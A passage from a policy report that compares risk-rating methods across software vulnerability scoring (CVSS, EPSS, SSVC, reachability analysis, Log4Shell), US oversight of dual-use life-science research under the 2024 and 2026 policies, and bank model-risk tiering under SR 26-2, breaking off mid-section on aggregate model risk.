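The studies measure slightly different things, and none uses a random sample of all software. Zhou and colleagues chose projects with fewer than 20 flagged flaws for the manual check, and Shi and colleagues started from dependency updates that developers had proposed in popular projects. Still, in all four samples at least two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

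One reason is that products use only small parts of the libraries they include. For six major flaws, Pu and colleagues found that almost 23% of the packages that directly listed the vulnerable library never imported any code from it. Zhou and colleagues describe a Ruby project with ten flagged flaws in the ActiveSupport library. Almost all of the flaws involved attacks over the web, and the project never loaded the modules that contained them.

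A reachable function is not necessarily exploitable, because an attacker also has to get malicious input to it. Zhou and colleagues cut the alerts for 16 projects from 113 to 42 by dropping flaws in functions the projects never used, but 33 of the remaining alerts were still false. Reachability analysis helped less when Shi and colleagues tested Google's OSV-Scanner on 30 Go cases. Without the analysis, the scanner flagged 29 cases, 7 of them real. Adding it cut the total to 21 but made the scanner miss one of the real cases.

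Missing a real flaw is the more dangerous mistake, because people stop looking once a flaw is marked "not reachable". Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran two Python programs to check such verdicts. In asciinema, a terminal recorder, their tool had marked 123 functions as unreachable, and 113 of them ran. In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 ran. The researchers picked these programs because two call graphs differed on them, so the error rates are probably not typical. But the cause could arise in many programs, because Python code often passes functions as values, and a tool that misses one call also misses everything reached only through that call. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

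AI agents can now do much of this work. In the test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the project was affected in 89% of cases, at an average cost of $1.08, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 88%, at $0.60. Answering "not affected" every time would have scored 71%. GPT-5.5 caught only 73% of the affected projects, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 88%. Both developers have since released newer models, so agents can probably do at least this well now. The human experts needed about half an hour per case and sometimes disagreed at first.

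### Estimating the chance of an attack

Attackers may never use a flaw, even if it is reachable and severe. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS updates its estimates daily.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts 30-day EPSS estimates to yearly ones by making the simplifying assumption that the monthly chance stays constant. On that assumption, a 5% chance over 30 days becomes about 46% over a year.

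Unlike the other four tools, EPSS gives each flaw one number, wherever the flaw occurs. A score of 0.9 means attackers will probably use the flaw somewhere. It doesn't measure whether they can reach a particular hospital. EPSS therefore adds some of the information about likelihood that the base score lacks, but it doesn't adapt the rating to a product.

Researchers usually compare the coverage of EPSS and CVSS at the same level of effort. Effort is the share of flaws that an organisation sets out to fix, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it would have fixed. A common policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more means setting out to fix 50.7% of about 239,000 scored flaws, according to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* by Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS.

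In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) independently compared EPSS and CVSS on flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. They ranked the flaws by the scores available 30 days after publication, then checked which ones CISA added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws CISA added, 16 were in the top 5% by EPSS and 5 were in the top 5% by CVSS.

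The CVSS result depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. Of the 1,919 places on the list, 1,678 went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, chosen from 3,743 with that score. The image library also scores 9.8 under worst-case assumptions. Even the luckiest choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40 exploited flaws, so EPSS was clearly better in 2025. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but breaking the ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5. In each period, the two lists combined missed more than half of the exploited flaws.

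Companies that work on EPSS data report much better results. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports 93% coverage for EPSS, compared with 37% for a strategy that takes the same effort but relies on CVSS scores of 9 or more. One likely reason for the better results is that Cyentia counted attacks on flaws of all ages, and 38% of the exploitation it observed targeted flaws more than ten years old. Attacks are easier to predict for a flaw with a long record of them than for one published last month.

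The academic results have weaknesses too. CISA's list is short. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) compared its 1,513 flaws with the 4,599 on a private company's list, so some of the "misses" and "false alarms" may be wrong. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS, but version 5 came out in June 2026, and Empirical Security reports a 23% improvement.

EPSS is better for ranking flaws than for declaring one safe. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that fewer than 20% of the flaws they studied from CISA's list had an EPSS score above 0.5 at any point before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no EPSS score by then.

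### One flaw, two organisations

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does away with the number and gives an action. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Carnegie Mellon institute whose researchers criticised the CVSS formula. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out a decision tree for organisations that use software and have to decide how quickly to install a fix. The tree asks about four things:

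1. **Exploitation:** Is there no sign of an attack, a public demonstration of how to attack, or active exploitation?
2. **System Exposure:** Is the system's exposure to attackers small, controlled or open?
3. **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
4. **Human Impact:** Is the danger to people and to the organisation's mission low, medium, high or very high?

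Each of the 72 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now. "Scheduled" means installing the fix during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting all resources into the fix and, if necessary, pausing normal operations.

Suppose the image library has a flaw that attackers are already exploiting with automated tools. A hospital uses the library in an internet-facing system that its emergency department relies on. A small firm has the same library on an isolated test machine that holds nothing important.

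| Question | Hospital | Test machine |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Active | Active |
| System Exposure | Open | Small |
| Automatable | Yes | Yes |
| Human Impact | Very high | Low |
| **Action** | **Immediate** | **Scheduled** |

The two paths differ at System Exposure and again at Human Impact, and it takes both differences to produce the full gap. The hospital's action would drop to out-of-cycle if it could isolate its system without changing anything else, and the firm's would rise to out-of-cycle if it connected its test machine to the open internet.

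Changing the other answers shows how much depends on judgement. The hospital would still have to act immediately if it rated Human Impact high, but would act out-of-cycle if it rated it medium. The firm would move from scheduled to out-of-cycle if it rated the impact medium. If nobody had yet exploited the flaw or shown how to, the hospital's action would be out-of-cycle and the firm could defer. Only three of the 72 combinations of answers lead to "immediate", and all three require active exploitation, open exposure and at least a high human impact.

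*CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* explains that CERT/CC dropped the numerical score because people often misused or misread CVSS scores. CERT/CC regards SSVC as a complement to CVSS, whose metrics can serve as inputs to an SSVC decision tree. The main drawback is that results are hard to compare between organisations, because CERT/CC allows two teams to attach different actions to the same combination of answers if they document the choice and apply it consistently. CISA has its own version of the tree for US governments and critical infrastructure.

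### Log4Shell and the components nobody knew about

An organisation can use these tools only if it knows that it has the component. Many organisations didn't know this in December 2021, when a flaw called Log4Shell became public in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep records of events. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing the text into a login form. The flaw had a CVSS base score of 10.0. Shi and colleagues report that it affected hundreds of millions of devices and 93% of enterprise cloud environments.

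Google's Open Source Insights team counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages that month, over 8% of those in Maven Central, the main public collection. Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly. The others depended on it through one or more other packages. In more than 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was more than one level down, most often five levels and in some cases nine. This first count was too broad, and a later one that included only the part of Log4j with the flaw came to about 17,000 packages.

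Even with a perfect SSVC decision tree, a hospital could not have begun to assess a flaw in a library it had never heard of. The usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every component in a product, but these lists can be badly incomplete. Zhou and colleagues tested two popular SBOM tools on Gym, an OpenAI library for training AI systems. Gym's requirements file listed 15 components, and the tools found 5 of them. The full list, including indirect components, had 32.

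The tools did much better with lock files, which record the exact version of everything a developer installed. Both tools correctly identified all 237,576 dependencies from the lock files of Rust projects. So tools can produce an accurate list for software whose developers keep lock files, but that doesn't help the owner of an old device whose manufacturer never made a list.

Depth alone is not a good reason to ignore a component. Pu and colleagues did find that the real effects of the 27 flaws they studied faded within a few steps along the chain, but this was because products further down seldom called the faulty code. A logging library is probably an exception, since programs routinely send it text from strangers.

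### Who should do the re-scoring

The main objection to re-scoring is that it shifts the work to the people who know least about the component. The experts in the test by Shi and colleagues needed half an hour per case. At that rate, 1,000 integrators would spend 500 hours on a single flaw. If they resembled the test's sample, about 700 would find that the flaw didn't affect them. Many would lack the source code or the expertise to find out.

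Suppliers can reply that they need to do the analysis only once. If the 1,000 deployments were copies of 20 products, 20 suppliers could investigate in 10 hours and publish VEX statements that every customer's software could read.

That answers much of the objection, but the statements have to come from the suppliers of the finished products. Log4j's maintainers could not have said whether a product they had never seen was affected. A library's maintainers can, however, name the faulty function in a form that software can read. Go's vulnerability database already does this, which let Zhou and colleagues automatically cut 121 alerts to 31. For most other languages, that information is embedded in ordinary text, and developers of major SBOM tools told the researchers that this was a known bottleneck.

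Customers also have to trust the supplier, which has a commercial interest in answering "not affected". A wrong answer from the supplier could mislead every customer at once, whereas a mistake by one integrator affects only its own systems.

The objection is therefore strongest when integrators have to investigate someone else's code, and much weaker when the questions are about their own circumstances. Only the hospital knows that its emergency department depends on the system. Suppliers can help by listing the settings under which "not affected" holds, much as safety engineers state the assumptions behind a component's assessment.

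## Dual-use research review: how close a result is to harm

A research result is also a component that other scientists build on, and the laboratory that produced it cannot know who they will be or what they will make. People who study how a disease spreads usually want to stop it, but someone else could use their findings to do harm. Policymakers call research that could be used either way dual-use research. The maintainer of a faulty software library can fix it and ask users to update, but nobody can take back a finding that people have read. Reviewers therefore try to rate research before it starts, when they have only a proposal.

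The US government does this mainly through its grants. Its policies cover the life sciences research it funds and set duties for the institutions that receive the money. Until July 2026, the ratings depended on lists of dangerous organisms and experiments and on a judgement about how easily someone could misuse the results. The government then replaced that system with one that bars funding for some research.

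### The older definition

The last version of the older system was the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). To decide whether a project was "dual use research of concern", a reviewer had to answer three questions:

1. Can experts reasonably anticipate that the research will provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply?
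2. Could someone do that "with no, or only minor, modification"?
3. Would the misuse pose a significant threat, for example to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security?

Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but they can ignore outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

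This standard applies to what the research will produce, so a reviewer doesn't have to estimate how many people want to cause harm or how likely they are to succeed. Only the definition's phrase about minor modification bears on the chance of successful misuse.

### Distance as part of risk

That phrase refers to how much work someone would still have to do to cause harm with a component. CVSS base scores have no equivalent, because an analyst scoring a library assumes that somebody has already built a plausible product around it. The closest CVSS metric is an optional one for whether working attack code exists, which records work that others have already done.

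Suppose a group trying to misuse a finding has a 10% chance of completing each remaining difficult step, and the steps are independent. The group has a 10% chance of success if the finding is one step from harm, and a 0.1% chance if it is three steps away. If both findings could do the same damage, the nearer one carries 100 times the expected harm.

Distance can also shrink after the review. If better tools raise the chance of completing each step to 50%, the nearer finding gives a 50% chance of success and the more distant one 12.5%. The gap between them falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 4, and the more distant finding becomes 125 times as dangerous, although the finding itself hasn't changed. The 2024 policy tied its definition to "current understanding" and had researchers reassess their work throughout a project, but a reassessment could do much less after publication.

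The test also keeps the definition from covering most of biology, since almost any knowledge about disease could contribute to harm with enough further work. However, the 2024 policy does not define "minor". *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy. One participant imagined a diligent scientist who realises that bioterrorists could use some piece of basic research, and said, "He's not wrong. He may not be right either, but where is that line?"

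### How lists decided what reviewers saw

For most projects, reviewers never considered how close the results were to harm. In its main category, the 2024 policy required a formal assessment only if a project involved a listed agent (an organism or toxin) and experts could anticipate a listed outcome. Reviewers then applied the definition of dual-use research of concern to the projects that met both conditions.

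The list of agents included those that federal law already regulates most tightly, all pathogens in the government's highest risk group, and most of those in the second highest. The nine listed outcomes included making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A second category, for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, had its own list of outcomes and an additional review by the federal department that would fund the work.

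The 2024 policy merged and expanded three earlier ones, from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered dual-use research of concern and also relied on lists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), published in a newsletter for a federation of biology societies, describes the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens.

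Lists are quick to use, and two people who look up the same organism should get the same answer. But lists miss organisms and experiments that nobody thought to include. One workshop participant worried about a list becoming "so absolute that things that are outside the list are now automatically okay".

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, selected four past student entries to iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, that a separate group of experts thought merited review. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of them. One team had tried to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, which can carry disease. The main worry was that someone might have been able to adapt the team's methods to other pathogens. The organisers added new rules the following year and now regard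 the project as a near miss.

The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to "remain vigilant" about research outside its lists. It also deliberately left some dangerous organisms off the main list, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

### The policy of July 20, 2026

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, but the administration released it on July 28, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

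The new policy calls itself a shift from a list-based approach to a "risk-based approach". Its main subject is "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function is an awkward term because, as Gillum and colleagues explain, scientists use it both for routine methods of studying genes and for much riskier experiments that deliberately enhance a pathogen. The policy's definition has two parts. The research must involve at least one of seven outcomes:

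- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity.

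How the policy treats a project depends on how likely the project is to produce one of the seven outcomes. The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them. Research that only "could potentially result in" one counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and goes to a single independent review body for all federal agencies. The researchers and their institution must submit a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The body then checks that the work does not belong in the prohibited group and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

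Whatever the topic, a separate rule bars federal agencies from funding life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern.

| Question | 2024 policy, main category | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents count? | Those on a list | Any that can harm a living thing, food, materials or natural resources |
| Which outcomes count? | Nine | Seven |
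| How likely must the outcome be? | "Reasonably anticipated" | "Substantial risk" for the ban, "could potentially result" for review |
| How close must the result be to harm? | "No, or only minor, modification" | No test |
| How bad must the harm be? | A "significant threat" | "Significant negative societal consequences" |
| What follows? | The agency weighs benefits against risks and approves safeguards | A ban, or review by the independent body |

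### What became of the distance test

The new policy drops the minor-modification test, and its definitions don't mention dual-use research of concern. It moves only partly away from lists, removing the list of agents but keeping a list of seven outcomes that largely overlap with the earlier nine.

The wording on likelihood has become less clear. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" with the same explanation that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", which excludes highly unlikely outcomes. But the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function research uses "could potentially result in" instead, so a reviewer has to guess whether the exclusion still applies.

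Some of the older concern with misuse remains. Researchers have to consider "informational" risks, and the negative consequences can include an "information hazard", so a reviewer may still count the danger that someone else will misuse a finding. But "could result in" sets no limit on how much that other person would have to do first, whereas CVSS analysts are supposed to assume a *reasonable* worst case.

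Dropping the test makes sense for some research. The 2024 policy didn't use it to decide what belonged in the pandemic category, because a pathogen that could start a pandemic is dangerous as soon as it exists. It could escape and cause harm without anyone modifying it. The 2026 policy in effect applies the same reasoning to every biological agent, including many for which the main worry is what others might do with the knowledge.

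For example, the 2024 policy would not have required a review of the cockroach fungus project, because the fungus was not on the list. Under the 2026 policy, the fungus would seem to count as a biological agent, since it harms a living organism, and the project aimed to make it more harmful. The need for a review would then depend on whether the research "could" have significant negative consequences for society. The fungus itself probably could not, but the methods might if someone adapted them to a different organism. The policy doesn't specify how much adaptation would be too much for that harm to count.

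Potential benefits also count for less under the 2026 policy. In 2024, an agency could approve research in either category if it found that the benefits justified the risks. The 2026 policy states that in some clear cases the benefits never justify the risks. Reviewers are still told to weigh a possible contribution to medical countermeasures, but that instruction appears only in a footnote to the definition.

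### Designs that exist only on a computer

Under the policy, the U.S. Government does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer unless an entity of concern is involved. Such research may include developing models and software, or using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on the computed result, and the agent would meet either definition of gain-of-function research.

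In this report's terms, the design is a component and the laboratory that makes the organism is the integrator. The government's rule starts to apply at integration. This is a kind of distance rule, because a file cannot infect anyone. It does not cover a great deal of harmless modelling, and it is easier to apply than a judgement about minor modification.

The rule measures distance from harm by the kind of work and not by how much work remains, which is a weakness because it treats a vague idea and a complete design alike. It also depends on the laboratory step taking place where the policy applies. Someone with a published design and no federal grant would not have to submit a proposal to anyone. Policymakers evidently consider the area unsettled, since the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work where biology and AI meet. Developers of AI models have their own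 thresholds for dangerous biological capabilities, which a later section covers.

### The suspended projects

Officials had applied a similar definition of gain-of-function research before the new policy came out. In June 2025, NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) announced suspensions and the immediate termination of some projects abroad, using the executive order's definitions.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, reported that more than 40 awards were suspended, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under a clause about making an agent resistant to treatment, and that clause reappears almost word for word in the 2026 policy. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, persists despite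 treatment or evades the immune system, and in others researchers were trying to weaken it.

NIH officials disagreed about which projects to include. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overrode staff experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that could fall under the definition. The staff made that list, then "inappropriately" decided which projects really were dangerous and shortened it. NIH said Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to follow under the new policy.

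The two accounts are compatible. The staff tried to identify research that was dangerous, while Memoli wanted them to identify everything that might be. The 2026 policy puts these in separate tiers, which should make this misunderstanding less likely. But the dispute also shows how much the word "potential" can widen a review. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and pausing research on drug resistance also does harm. In a July 2025 letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the signatories argued that the suspensions hampered the development of treatments and that the paused research already received a high level of scrutiny.

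### The arguments over the new policy

The government first argues that some experiments are not worth doing under any safeguards. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an opinion article in which NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described categories of research "too risky to pursue", including dangerous gain-of-function research and international research without proper oversight. Even a small chance of a pandemic can outweigh the benefits of a single study. The White House policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons.

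Critics mostly accept the need for oversight but object to the wording. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad and the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. The policy's text supports this complaint. It permits potential dangerous gain-of-function research after a review that requires researchers to submit a risk mitigation plan, but it defines that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" either kind of research.

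The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, is also worried. He said that officials might implement the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

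The penalties could plausibly discourage legitimate research, though it is too early to measure the effect. Researchers have to attest in writing whether their proposal meets either definition. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly, they can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not covered. A cautious scientist would therefore declare a project that might be covered and wait for the review, or choose a different topic. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society said that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

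### Whether reviewers agree

All of these systems depend on different people reaching similar conclusions about the same proposal. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Greene and colleagues, who asked 18 experts and 49 students to assess the four iGEM projects in 2021. Participants read four to eight pages about a project, worked through questions adapted from official guidance and were carefully taught the government's definition. They then rated the project's risk on a five-point scale. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

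For some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. They also disagreed substantially about what the teams should do, choosing from eight options that ranged from more training to stopping the project.

The experts differed just as much about the field as a whole. With the definition in front of them, they estimated that anywhere from 3% to 100% of current synthetic biology research could be of concern. The averages, 46% for experts and 48% for students, don't show this disagreement.

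Individuals made these ratings, whereas institutions use committees of at least five people, and discussion might bring opinions closer together. Greene and colleagues reply that if individuals differ this much, small committees at different institutions will probably differ too. The reviewers also rated projects that the lists would have missed, so they might agree more about a well-known pathogen. This limitation matters less under the 2026 policy, which relies on judgement for all organisms.

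Other evidence is weaker but consistent with this. The workshop participants expected two institutions to interpret the same rules very differently. In a survey on the 2014 policy, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* found that 52% of respondents at government institutions said their workplace conducted what they considered dual-use research of concern, compared with 17% at commercial ones. Respondents whose institutions had larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research. Larger teams may be better at noticing it, or institutions that do risky work may hire more biosafety staff.

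CVSS users often disagree too, but they can check their answers against published examples. The workshop participants wanted similar examples that break down real cases to show what the concern was. One participant suggested replacing words such as "potentially" and "highly likely" with the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use.

The independent review body could help, because one group would apply one standard to every proposal it received. But it would see only the projects that researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies had first recognised as possibly covered, using the same disputed definitions.

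The U.S. Government set deadlines of October 18, 2026 (90 days) for establishing the body and November 17 (120 days) for agencies to issue guidance to institutions. As of early December, neither the body nor the guidance seems to have appeared publicly, although an agency may have issued guidance with little publicity. Any delay prolongs the suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research under the 2025 order, which continues until both the guidance and the review process are in place.

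## Bank model tiers: purpose, exposure and shared dependence

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, to spot fraud and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. A large bank has more models than its specialists can examine closely, so it ranks them, usually in a few tiers. The tier determines how much testing independent staff do before anyone relies on a model, how often they recheck it, and who has to approve it. A bank generally knows what it plans to do with a model and can rate it for that use, whereas biosafety reviewers have to imagine what strangers might do with a result.

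US regulators define "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. Their examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. If a faulty model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the harm to that person may therefore count for little in the rating, unless the refusal also costs the bank money or breaks the law.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

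For 15 years, US banks worked from model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the guidance to banks' growing use of models, which new capital rules had encouraged. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* puts more weight on the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme market stress.

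SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, and for the board or its delegates to approve the bank's policies on model risk and review them annually. It called materiality important but, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, gave banks no framework for assessing it.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which sets no fixed schedule for validation and does not list duties for the board. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. A bank's tiers are therefore mostly its own management tool.

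The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The change saves a lot of paperwork, but it excludes simple tools before anyone assesses how much harm their errors could cause. For example, one wrong formula in a spreadsheet that adds up a bank's largest loans could do serious damage, but SR 26-2 would not cover that spreadsheet.

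### How the 2026 scheme works

The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, builds up a model's risk in four steps:

1. **Inherent risk** comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of the available data. It rises as a model becomes more complex or depends on more assumptions, or on more critical ones.
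2. **Exposure** is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it with a number, such as the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
3. **Purpose** is a judgement about the nature and importance of the job. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.
4. **Materiality** combines exposure and purpose. The overall risk is the inherent risk "in the context of model materiality".

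Inherent risk mainly reflects the chance of a failure (*p* in this report's first section), and materiality the harm it would do (*x*). The agencies don't say how to combine them. One bank might multiply the two scores, while another might set the tier by materiality and use inherent risk only to settle close cases.

SR 26-2 warns that a similar model at two banks may present different risks. If two banks use the same credit score, one for $200 million of loans and the other for $12 billion, the second has 60 times the exposure. Inherent risk may differ too because, despite its name, it depends partly on the bank's own data. If one bank keeps poor records of its customers' incomes, the model's inputs are worse and inherent risk rises at that bank alone.

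The agencies also warn that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misuses it. For example, a bank might build a score from the records of salaried employees and then apply it to farmers, whose income arrives once or twice a year. Nobody could find that fault by inspecting the model alone, because *p* depends on how the model is used as well as on *x*.

### One credit-scoring model in two uses

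SR 26-2 doesn't name any tiers, so each bank has to design its own. The following three tiers are an illustration.

| Tier | Which models | Testing before use | Later reviews | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material, with higher inherent risk | Independent staff test the design, data and results | Every year | A senior risk committee |
| 2 | Material, with lower inherent risk | Independent staff test the main assumptions and the results | Every two years | The head of model risk |
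| 3 | Immaterial | Basic checks and an entry in the bank's list of models | When performance or use changes | The manager whose team uses it |

Suppose a bank has trained a machine-learning model on ten years of loan records to estimate each borrower's chance of default. The model uses many variables in ways that are hard to follow, so its inherent risk is relatively high. The marketing department wants to use it to choose which customers receive a leaflet about loans, and the lending department wants to use it to approve and price loans.

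| | Choosing who gets a leaflet | Approving and pricing loans |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Higher | Higher |
| Exposure | A $50,000 mailing | A $12 billion portfolio |
| Purpose | Marketing, with a separate credit check for anyone who applies | Managing the bank's credit risk |
| Materiality | Immaterial | High |
| **Tier** | **3** | **1** |

If the model picks the wrong customers for the leaflet, the bank wastes at most the $50,000 and loses some business. If it understates the portfolio's default rate by one percentage point, and the bank loses 60 cents on each dollar that defaults, the bank loses $72 million more than it expected ($12 billion × 0.01 × 0.6).

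The leaflet model could also move to Tier 1 without a change to its code if a manager noticed that its scores were good and started using them to pre-approve loans. SR 26-2 therefore suggests that banks track immaterial models and watch for conditions that could make them material. When a bank extends any model beyond its original purpose, the agencies advise it to consider further analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls.

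The weak point is that each bank decides for itself which models are material. A department that wants to start using a model soon has a reason to call it immaterial. To counter this, SR 26-2 relies on "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts who are independent of the department and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. The agencies cite no evidence on whether two banks would put the same model in the same tier. Banks are probably not much more consistent than CVSS users or biosafety reviewers, who often disagree among themselves.

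### Models a bank buys from someone else

A bank that builds its own model is both maker and integrator, so it can know the model's faults and what is at stake in using it. It loses that advantage when it buys the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may keep its code, data or methodology private, but still considers it important that someone inside or outside the bank validates the product.

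Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts, and a vendor's secrecy affects them differently. Checking conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, which is difficult if the vendor won't describe them. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change. A bank can do much of the outcomes analysis and monitoring without the vendor's help. If a purchased score predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 300 do, the bank knows something is wrong without seeing any code.

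However, the bank would not know whether the cause was a flaw in the model, a recession, or a change in the kind of people who apply, to name some possibilities. It also learns nothing about the applicants it turned down, because they never had a chance to repay. The results arrive a year after the bank made the loans. Outcomes analysis is therefore good at catching frequent errors in a stable business but poor at catching rare ones, a serious limit when a single bad year accounts for most of the expected loss.

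According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, SR 11-7 had gone further by calling on banks to obtain evidence from vendors about how they had developed a model, and to have contingency plans in case a vendor's service was disrupted. SR 26-2 asks banks to understand the vendor's model, including its design and development data, and does not explicitly ask for contingency plans. The firm advises banks that depend heavily on outside models to consider that change carefully.

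The general rules on vendors may also change. In September 2026, US regulators proposed new guidance on the risks of working with outside companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November, they gave the public more time to respond (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

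### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors also ask for ratings that depend on use. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its statement SS1/23 to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It asks them to tier models by materiality and complexity, with materiality likewise based on both size and purpose. Canada's supervisor asks for a risk rating for each model in Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

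The main difference from SR 26-2 is that neither excludes generative AI. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. An international bank may therefore have to rate a language model under one country's guidance but not under another's.

### A hundred uses of one component

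Banks assign tiers one use at a time, which can hide a risk that many uses share. SR 26-2 tells banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes interactions between models, reliance on the same assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could damage several models at once.

Suppose a bank uses models for a hundred small tasks, and each task has a 1% chance per year of a failure that loses the bank one unit of money. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 unit a year, whether or not the failures are connected.

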